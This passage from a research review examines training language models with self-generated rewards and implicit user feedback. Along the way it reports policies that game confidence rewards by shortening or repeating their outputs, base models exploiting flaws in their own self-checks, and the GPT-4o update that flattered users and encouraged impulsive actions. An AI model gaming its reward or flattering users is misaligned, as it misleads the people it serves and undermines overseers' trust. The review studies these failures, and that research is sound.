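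The first results, in 2025, were impressive. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of these methods produced large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, occasionally matching stronger supervised training.

### Why the reward sharpens what is already there

With a drift penalty, the best policy is the starting one reweighted by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose the policy gives some answer 60% of the time, the vote rewards that answer with r = 1, and β = 0.5. The answer's new share is

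$$\frac{0.6\,e^{2}}{0.6\,e^{2} + 0.4} = \frac{4.43}{4.83} \approx 92\%$$

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Repeating the procedure with the resulting policy as the new starting point raises the share to about 99%.

He and colleagues turn this into a theorem about majority voting. They assume that the majority answer to a question never changes during training and that each update raises its share. The share then converges to 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks geometrically at the rate e^(−1/β). The final policy gives every other answer zero probability, and the responses that reach the majority answer keep the proportions they had in the starting policy. He and colleagues extend the analysis to confidence rewards by writing all of them as comparisons between probability distributions.

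As stated, the second assumption is too weak, because a share that rises at every step could still level off at 80%. The rate also assumes that each update starts from the current policy and runs to completion, whereas real training carries out only part of each update. If the anchor were a fixed starting model, the share in the example would stop at 92%. These points affect the speed and end point of the change, but its direction is hard to dispute.

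The theorem alone does not predict that training will harm the model. If the majority answer to every question stayed the same, as the first assumption requires, the policy would end up as accurate as a majority vote of the starting model, which is usually more accurate than a single response. Accuracy can fall below its starting level only if the majority answers get worse. This happens in practice, and the first assumption does not hold in those runs.

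### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model matched or beat the same model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising.

One set of experiments tested five intrinsic rewards with different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of responses per question. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

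The rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the policy wrote shorter and shorter answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards that averaged entropy or log-probability over the tokens made the policy repeat itself, because a phrase it has already written several times is easy to predict.

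To see what happens to individual answers, the team trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its original answer and became more confident in it.

However, training on one problem also affected others. The team picked six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and tracked the model's answers to two problems outside the training data. Both answers went from wrong to right. Such effects can help, but they can also change the majority answers to thousands of other questions, which would explain why the theorem's first assumption fails on large datasets.

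### What sets the time of collapse

He et al. conclude that the starting model matters more than the training settings. They measured reward accuracy, the share of responses for which the intrinsic reward agrees with the true one. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above 80% throughout. An ordinary Qwen2.5 base model of the same size fell to almost zero by step 200, and the Llama-3.1-8B base model failed by step 40. Small batches and many responses per question made collapse happen sooner, but the order of the models stayed much the same.

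The team therefore proposes testing a model by its Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on true answers. With fast settings, the models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. The comparison used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers.

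Seven models is a small sample, but a developer choosing between base models could use a test like this, which takes little compute. Although He and colleagues describe it as needing no true answers, their own definition of reward accuracy requires comparing the intrinsic reward with the true one. A developer would therefore need an answer key for at least a sample of the questions, or some other sign of collapse.

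Dataset size also affects stability. In 600-step runs on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. He et al. suggest that the model memorizes a few answers without changing its general behaviour. This stability on small datasets makes test-time training relatively safe, and a run on the 40 problems of one competition improved scores on that competition and on another.

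They also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong on almost all of them. Scores on other problems still rose, which makes the small runs look safe. But it is unclear what the model was learning, since hardly any of the labels were correct.

Checking answers may be a better use of the model's judgement. In the puzzle Countdown, the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. He and colleagues had the policy judge its own solutions with a separate prompt and used the verdict as the reward. This raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters from just over 60% to over 80%. The base models at first exploited errors in their own checking, and the accuracy of the reward dipped around step 200 before recovering. The method depends on checking being easier than solving, and the difference is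 unusually large in Countdown.

### The same pattern in programming

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming problems. They left out majority voting because two correct programs can look completely different, and a developer who can run programs to compare them already has part of what a verifier needs. Their main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the training set had 6,753 problems.

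Training on real test cases reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at step 100. Rewarding negative entropy did better for a while, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but later declined. With self-certainty as the reward, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

The responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 when the reward came from test cases. Some of the early gain may come from finishing within the 8,192-token limit. Confidence also became less informative, because training raised it for right and wrong programs alike and narrowed the difference that the reward depends on.

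If the early gains are real, a developer might start with a confidence reward and switch to test cases later. Jin and colleagues tried this with checkpoints from the self-certainty run, training each for another 40 steps on test cases. The checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as training on test cases from the start, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. With two of the other rewards, the late checkpoints did almost as well as the early ones. A confidence reward can therefore replace some test cases early in training, but it did not produce a better final model.

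Test-time training on 279 LiveCodeBench problems slowed the decline but did not prevent it. He and colleagues found that training on 128 mathematics problems was safe but training on 512 was not, and 279 falls between the two.

### Buying a few true answers

If wrong majorities cause the collapse, correcting some of them should help. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed the cause in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. In their runs, the accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before performance dropped, and leaving out every question with a wrong majority kept training stable.

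The CARE method uses true answers for 20% of the questions and trains two small classifiers during the run. One estimates whether the majority answer to a question is right, using signals such as the spread of answers, response lengths and the model's internal activations. The other estimates how much a true answer would change the update. CARE keeps the majority answer as the label where it looks reliable, uses true answers where they would change the update most, and drops the remaining questions.

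In the earlier example with five votes for 12, two for 15 and one for 9, GRPO's advantages under the majority label are +0.77 for the responses that answer 12 and −1.29 for the rest. If the correct answer is 15, the true advantages are +1.73 for the two correct responses and −0.58 for the others. The distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight responses. If no response were correct, the true advantages would be zero and the distance would be 2.8. CARE therefore uses its budget on questions that the policy sometimes gets right but usually gets wrong.

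The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3 base models of three sizes.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority vote for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, true answers for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

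Adding true answers for a random fifth of the questions did not improve on majority voting alone. Wang and colleagues got better results when they trained only on that fifth and dropped the majority-labelled questions. A developer who can afford only a few true answers therefore has reason to be wary of labelling the remaining questions by majority vote. CARE comes close to full supervision at the largest size, partly because it doesn't use the policy's own answers as labels for many questions.

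### Does Selective Internal Feedback escape the limit?

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* keeps the confidence signal but changes how training uses it. In its runs of Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B, validation accuracy fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. The researchers suspected that averaging was the problem, because a few very confident stretches can give a response a high score even if the model's confidence was low elsewhere. When they rewarded only the most confident tenth of the tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then dropped sharply, whereas rewarding only the least confident tenth preserved more of the gain.

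Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty and takes ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced from the most to the least confident. One response beats another if its average self-certainty is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. SIF ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions where all rewards are equal.

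The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. SIF's figures are for its final checkpoint, while those for every other method are for the checkpoint that scored best on validation problems with known answers.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Intuitor | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| TTRL | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
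| SIF | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| True answers | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

SIF clearly lasts longer than Intuitor, and random filtering of responses did not reproduce the effect. But SIF is still subject to the limit that the theorem describes. The theorem is about majority voting and does not strictly cover SIF, whose winners can change from one batch to the next, but the underlying argument applies because every reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, with no outside information about the answers. SIF is more selective about which of the policy's preferences it sharpens, though late in training the responses it kept were only slightly more accurate than the whole batch (73.3% compared with 71.1%).

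The main runs were also short, lasting 115 steps compared with the 1,000 or so that He and colleagues reached with their most stable settings. Even in that time, accuracy on SIF's training batches fell from 75.2% to 71.1% between the middle and the end of training. The researchers prove, for a very simple artificial policy, that optimizing average self-certainty can first raise accuracy and then destroy it, but they do not prove that SIF is stable.

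SIF does better than using true answers on both Qwen models, which is odd because self-certainty can hardly contain more information about correctness than an answer key. One likely explanation is that much of the gain has little to do with learning which answers are right.

### The random-reward control

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a series of increasingly useless rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

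| Reward goes to responses that | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 29.1 |
| Give the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Give a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Win a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Put any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding agreement adds 5.7 points more than the coin-toss reward, and rewarding true answers adds 7.7 more. A study that reported only the second row would omit this baseline and make agreement look nearly as good as an answer key. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

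When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, the Qwen models improved and most of the others did not. Random rewards produced the same divide between model families.

A habit of the Qwen mathematics models partly explains this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Every useless reward raised that share to about 90% or higher. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

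In a later revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute a random reward's ability to favour certain habits to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 hits the upper limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. On average, clipping lowers the probability of tokens that have risen past the upper limit and raises that of tokens that have dropped below the lower one, so it can only raise the probability of a very likely token. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account and attributes the gains to the strength of the model, because a strong model makes fewer mistakes for a random reward to reinforce.

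Wu and colleagues attribute much of the effect to test questions in the pretraining data. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

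They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Rewarding correct answers, with partial credit for close ones, steadily improved Qwen. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They also found that the usual chat format made the untrained Qwen base models look much weaker than they were, so part of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the idea that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

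Memorized questions cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, still saw gains when they used random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in training. A version from the end of the main pretraining phase gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs. One saved slightly later, after training on a small amount of higher-quality and task-focused text, started at 13.5% and gained 13.7 points on average, and its best run reached 57%.

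In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The training evidently brought out an ability that the model already had but rarely used. The averages are a better guide than the best runs to what a developer could achieve this way, because picking the best of 32 requires an answer key.

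Anyone who claims that a model improved by rewarding its own confidence should therefore also train the same model on the same questions with random rewards, and report the average over many runs. The test problems should be newer than the model, and at least one model should come from outside the Qwen family. The comparison should also use the best prompt for the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from showing the model a few worked examples, which requires no training.

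By this standard the evidence for SIF is incomplete. Its random-filtering test discards responses at random but keeps the confidence reward, so it doesn't show whether that reward is responsible for the gain. The gain was 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1.5 for Llama, as expected if the method mainly brings out Qwen's existing habits. About a quarter of the Qwen gain came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, where the score rose from 33.0% to 79.6%. Since the model specializes in mathematics, its initial score was probably low because of how it presented its answers. However, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards took more than 100 steps to help this small model, so the effect of random rewards might not explain much of a gain made in 115 steps.

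### Little evidence about helpfulness or tone

Nearly all of these experiments test mathematics, with some science and programming. The study by He and colleagues deliberately leaves out general self-rewarding methods. Agreement can work in mathematics because independent attempts at a problem are more likely to agree on the right answer than on any particular wrong one. There is no similar reason to trust agreement about tone. If a policy flatters the user in 60% of its replies and flattery counts as the majority style in a vote, the calculation that took an answer from 60% to 92% applies to flattery too.

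Confidence is no better suited to the task, because a model's most probable sentences were dull in the tests on creative writing. The closest thing to favourable evidence is the work on labels chosen for their internal coherence, but that work used a reward model separate from the policy.

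## Can ordinary user behaviour replace requested ratings?

A policy's confidence carries little information about the tone or helpfulness of its answers, but users react to both. They copy answers, skip them, edit drafts, rephrase requests and complain, and software can log all of this without asking for a rating. Ratings are scarcer. The usual figure is that 1% to 3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes it from a software company's blog.

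### Silence is not a negative label

A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but one who reads it and leaves may have found it just as useful. Copying also depends on the type of answer, since people paste facts and code into their own documents but rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, however much they liked it.

Suppose programmers ask a chatbot how to undo a mistake, and it shows some of them a one-line command and others a longer explanation of when to use each command. The longer answer is better, but fewer people copy it.

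| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who are satisfied | 60% | 90% |
| Satisfied readers who copy | 50% | 10% |
| All readers who copy | 30% | 9% |
| Satisfied readers among those who don't copy | 43% | 89% |

A reward model trained with copied answers labelled good and uncopied ones labelled bad will rank the short answer far above the long one, even though most of the long answer's "bad" labels come from satisfied readers. Collecting more data would not help, just as it does not help with labelling errors that depend on length.

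If developers knew how often satisfied readers copy each kind of answer, they could divide the overall copy rate by that figure to estimate the share of satisfied readers (30%/50% = 60% and 9%/10% = 90%) and correct the ranking. But the logs contain only the overall copy rates, 30% and 9%, shown in the third row of the table.

### ImplicitRM and its four hidden groups

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented at ICML in 2026, tries to estimate the missing rows. Its method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies a response only if they approve of it and are inclined to react. One small network estimates the probability that the user approves, p, and another estimates the probability that the user is inclined to react, t. Both take the prompt and response as input.

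A copied response must belong to the group with approval and a reaction. An uncopied response could belong to any of three other groups, with these probabilities:

$$\text{approval, no reaction: } \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt} \qquad \text{disapproval, inclined to react: } \frac{(1-p)t}{1-pt}$$

$$\text{disapproval, not inclined to react: } \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

For the long answer, p = 0.9 and t = 0.1, which gives shares of 89%, 1% and 10%. Training counts each uncopied showing as 89% good and 11% bad, instead of entirely bad. ImplicitRM recalculates these shares as the two networks improve.

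The method's unbiasedness theorem shows that if the group probabilities are correct, the training loss equals, on average, the loss developers would get from knowing every user's real opinion. But finding those probabilities is much of the problem. The logs determine only the product pt, so a 9% copy rate could mean that users approve of 10% of responses and copy 90% of those, or that they approve of 90% and copy 10% of those. The formulas also treat p and t symmetrically, so nothing in the loss determines which network measures approval. Something else has to distinguish them, such as the features the networks start from.

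In the main experiments, those features came from an existing reward model, so preference labels had already shaped them. ImplicitRM also helped with general language models. With Qwen3-8B, R² (the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain) rose from 0.48 to 0.75 on one dataset.

The experiments used three datasets with explicit labels rather than real clicks or copies. The researchers hid every negative label and some positive ones, then tested whether each method could recover the original labels on new examples. The table gives R² for the main experiments.

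| Dataset | Silence treated as disapproval | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating a missing reaction as disapproval does a lot of damage, but existing methods for data without negative labels already repair most of it. The comparison leaves out a model trained on all the original labels, so it doesn't measure how much information is lost when reactions are missing. The simulation also made the chance of a reaction depend on the recorded preference, so it may not reproduce biases caused by length or format.

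The researchers then used reward models trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data to train policies with GRPO. On HarmBench, a safety benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.91 for the best other method and 0.84 for the method that counted silence as disapproval. These tests measured only safety, so they would not detect a policy that had started refusing harmless requests.

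ImplicitRM also assumes that users copy only responses they approve of. Someone who copies a wrong answer to show a colleague how bad it is would count as satisfied.

### Reading behaviour

How a user reads an answer may indicate whether they prefer it, even if they never copy it or reply. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse positions and webcam estimates of gaze about ten times a second while paid workers asked chatbots questions. In 695 comparisons, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. They tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it.

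Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the team used all the data, including the test examples, to pick the 50 most useful features. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Mouse movement mattered more than gaze, partly because people had to move the mouse to scroll through long answers.

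The team used these predictions in a noise-tolerant version of DPO to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini scored the responses out of ten.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain over supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated choices | 0.11 |
| Text-only reward model | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 0.35 |

Oddly, predictions of the workers' choices were more useful than the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the predictions' confidence levels, which the noise-tolerant version of DPO could use. The stated choices had no confidence levels, so the run that used them relied on ordinary DPO. The comparison therefore does not show that watching people is better than asking them.

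This method needs a preference dataset, because the workers' stated choices taught the model what the movements meant. It also can't score a response that nobody has read, so each new round of training needs more readers.

### Edits to a draft

An edit avoids the problem of missing negatives because it supplies both halves of a preference pair. If a user changes a draft email before sending it, the edited version is probably better than the draft. Unlike a demonstration in supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't have to be the best possible email.

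Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, describe how good an edit has to be. Let R be the user's private opinion of a text, y the draft, ȳ the edited version and y\* the best possible version. An edit is α-informative if

$$R(\bar{y}) - R(y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[R(y^*) - R(y)\big]$$

If the draft is worth 4 and the best version is worth 10, an edit with α = 0.5 must raise the draft's value to at least 7, while one with α = 0.1 need only raise it to 4.6. The draft's distance from the best version is therefore at most 1/α times the improvement made by the edit. This distance and the improvement both shrink as the policy learns to make the changes users would otherwise have made. Edits that make the draft worse add an error, which is also divided by α.

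The CoRLL algorithm uses the user's edited version as the chosen response and the model's draft as the rejected one, then updates the policy with DPO. If the user cannot improve the draft, the algorithm normally makes no update.

Tucker and colleagues simulated the users with an "expert" model trained on preference data. In the main test, the expert generated several responses and returned the worst one that still beat the draft. They compared this with ordinary preference feedback, which used the expert's reward to choose the better of two responses from the policy. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's responses with those of the starting model.

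| Feedback | Summaries, win rate | Helpful assistant, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two policy responses | 56.0% | 54.4% |
| Slightly improved response | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Slightly improved response, sometimes worse than the draft | 67.3% | 58.9% |

In the last row, the share of "improvements" that were really worse rose above 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant, with almost no effect on the result. The advantage over ordinary preferences probably arose partly because the expert contributed text the policy might never have written, as real editors do. But this expert had learned from preference labels, so the experiment shows that edits can transmit the information in those labels, but not how much of it real people's edits contain.

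Real users also edit responses for reasons unrelated to quality. A user may add a colleague's name or change a meeting time that the model could not have known. Treating the original as a bad response could teach the model to guess such details.

Some evidence comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. It trains its deployed Composer model on user interactions and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are measures of user behaviour rather than independent tests of the code, and a model could improve both by attempting only easy changes.

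### Complaints and rephrased requests

Users often reveal in their next message what was wrong with the last answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of messages, users retried a request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Another 5% repeated the request without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

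These shares are approximate, because automatic classification is hard. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label every turn in a conversation as positive, negative or neither. Even with an improved prompt, the labels matched human annotations only 55% of the time.

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of users' complaints helps in training. When a user had complained about an answer, GPT-4o mini wrote a new one, either from the request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers and compared this with KTO, which makes praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely without needing pairs of answers to compare. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the test, and WildBench has longer,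 more complex requests from real users.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticized requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

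Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions, but on the longer ones it did worse than having the stronger model answer from scratch. For Vicuna, it did worse than no training. Much of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o mini, regardless of which requests the team used.

A complaint often reveals a wish that wasn't in the original request. If someone asks for a chart and later wants labels on the axes, training on the revised chart teaches the policy to add labels unasked. This helps when requests are vague, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it may make the policy follow instructions less closely when requests are detailed, as many in WildBench are. Their reward-model comparison on another set of conversations supports this. Answers that used the complaint beat fresh answers 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, but only 19%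 when it was given just the original request.

Jin and colleagues used complaints to make preference pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revised its own answer in light of the user's reply, and DPO used the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. With OpenAI's o3 as judge, the trained policy beat ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5%. Training on revisions made without the user's reply gave a win rate of 46.3%, so the reply accounted for about 6 points.

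This result relies heavily on preference labels, because the team filtered the pairs with an existing reward model. In a separate test, removing the filter cut the gain from 23.4 points to 2.5. Variety among users also helped, since conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than the same amount of data from ten.

DRIFT instead uses the answer the user complained about as the rejected response. The current policy then writes the chosen response with the complaint in its prompt. DRIFT doesn't need a stronger model or a reward model to check that the new answer is better. But GPT-4 had picked out the complaints using criteria learned from conversations with thumbs ratings, so explicit feedback still helped create the dataset.

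After two rounds of training on about 11,000 examples, the WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55.1 to 58.3 for the 14-billion-parameter version. SPIN, which instead used answers that had satisfied users as the chosen responses, reduced the scores to 37.9 and 44.0 in a smaller run. On AlpacaEval 2, the 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%. Most of that gain came from a preliminary stage of training on 491 pairs in which the user disliked one answer and liked the next. That stage had already raised the rate to 42.1%.

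Wang and colleagues got similar WildBench gains with UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's scores rather than users' complaints to identify rejected answers. The benefit may therefore come mainly from contrasting the policy's own writing with weaker answers, whatever their source.

### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) measure how a user's reply changes the probability of the model's answer. They don't classify the reply, write a revised answer or build a preference pair. The method uses real replies, whereas follow-up likelihood relied on invented ones.

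1. Take the conversation so far, x, the model's answer, y, and the user's next message, o.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives to each token of y after x.
3. Add o to the prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as guidance, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Make tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The advantage of token i is

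$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.05. The advantages are then +0.25 for "YES" and −2.48 for the comma, so training keeps the answer and discourages the extra words.

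The instruction in step 3 matters a great deal. By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities were fully consistent and it simply treated o as the message that came next, the token advantages would add up to

$$\log p(o \mid x, y) - \log p(o \mid x)$$

Users are more likely to complain about extra words after an answer that contains them, so this sum would be positive and training would reinforce the mistake. The method works only if the model uses the message as advice about what to write rather than as evidence of what it wrote.

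Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that was selected for signs of feedback and also used by DRIFT. They also tried a random selection from WildChat. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the Arena-Hard column covers mathematics and coding.

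| Model and conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Olmo3-7B before DPO, selected | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO, selected | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

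The gains are mostly small, but they don't come from imitating ChatGPT's answers in the logs, since supervised fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9. The random conversations give the cleanest evidence that ordinary replies contain a usable signal, because nobody had selected those conversations for feedback. The Olmo model before DPO, the closest to a policy without preference training, gained less than a point.

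The method worked much faster when adapting to one person's taste. Qwen3-4B beat its starting version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, and in more than 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. However, Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers. Unlike a simulated user, who has stable tastes and always replies, a real user may change the subject or leave.

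It seems to do little harm when a user changes the subject. In the team's examples, an unrelated follow-up, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email, produced advantages close to zero. It is a harder problem when a user leaves, because the method learns nothing from the final answer, whether the user was satisfied or gave up.

### When users reward flattery

A signal can measure approval accurately and still train the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

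The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that its changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 1, the honest answer scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.3, but with a weight of 2, the flattering answer scores higher, at 2.2 to 2.0.

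Testing the update on users did not catch the problem. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because user evaluations in A/B tests were good. Users who enjoy flattery will also favour it in a test. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

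Thumbs ratings are explicit feedback, so the episode is only indirect evidence about copying, edits and replies. Training on these behaviours could still reward flattery, since a flattered user has less reason to complain or rephrase. Asking for ratings less often would not remove the incentive to flatter.

Liu and colleagues found in conversation logs that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones, and that some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training on praise would reinforce that compliance. Learning only from complaints avoids directly rewarding the responses users praise. Wang and colleagues report that DRIFT did not increase toxicity or make models easier to manipulate into harmful answers, but their tests did not cover flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could deliberately steer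 a continually adapting model towards unsafe behaviour, and that their method cannot by itself distinguish such feedback from ordinary feedback.

### Consent

Users know that clicking a rating button gives the company feedback, but they may not know that editing an email does too. WildChat's users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations, and Chang and colleagues' workers agreed to have their mouse and gaze data recorded. The researchers did not keep the webcam video, but warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent.

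Tucker and colleagues say that users should know when a company may use their edits for personalization. They also point out that language models can memorize and reveal their training text, which is especially concerning when that text includes private emails. They expect the companies with the most users to benefit most, because passively collected data becomes more valuable as these methods improve.

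## Do these methods match preference-based training in direct comparisons?

A method can match preference training in three senses. Its reward may rank responses as accurately as a preference-trained reward model, the method may train an equally good policy, or it may get equal results for the same spending on labels, computation and use of other models. Researchers often report ranking accuracy because they can measure it without training a policy, but developers care more about the policy and what it costs.

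### Accurate ranking does not guarantee a good policy

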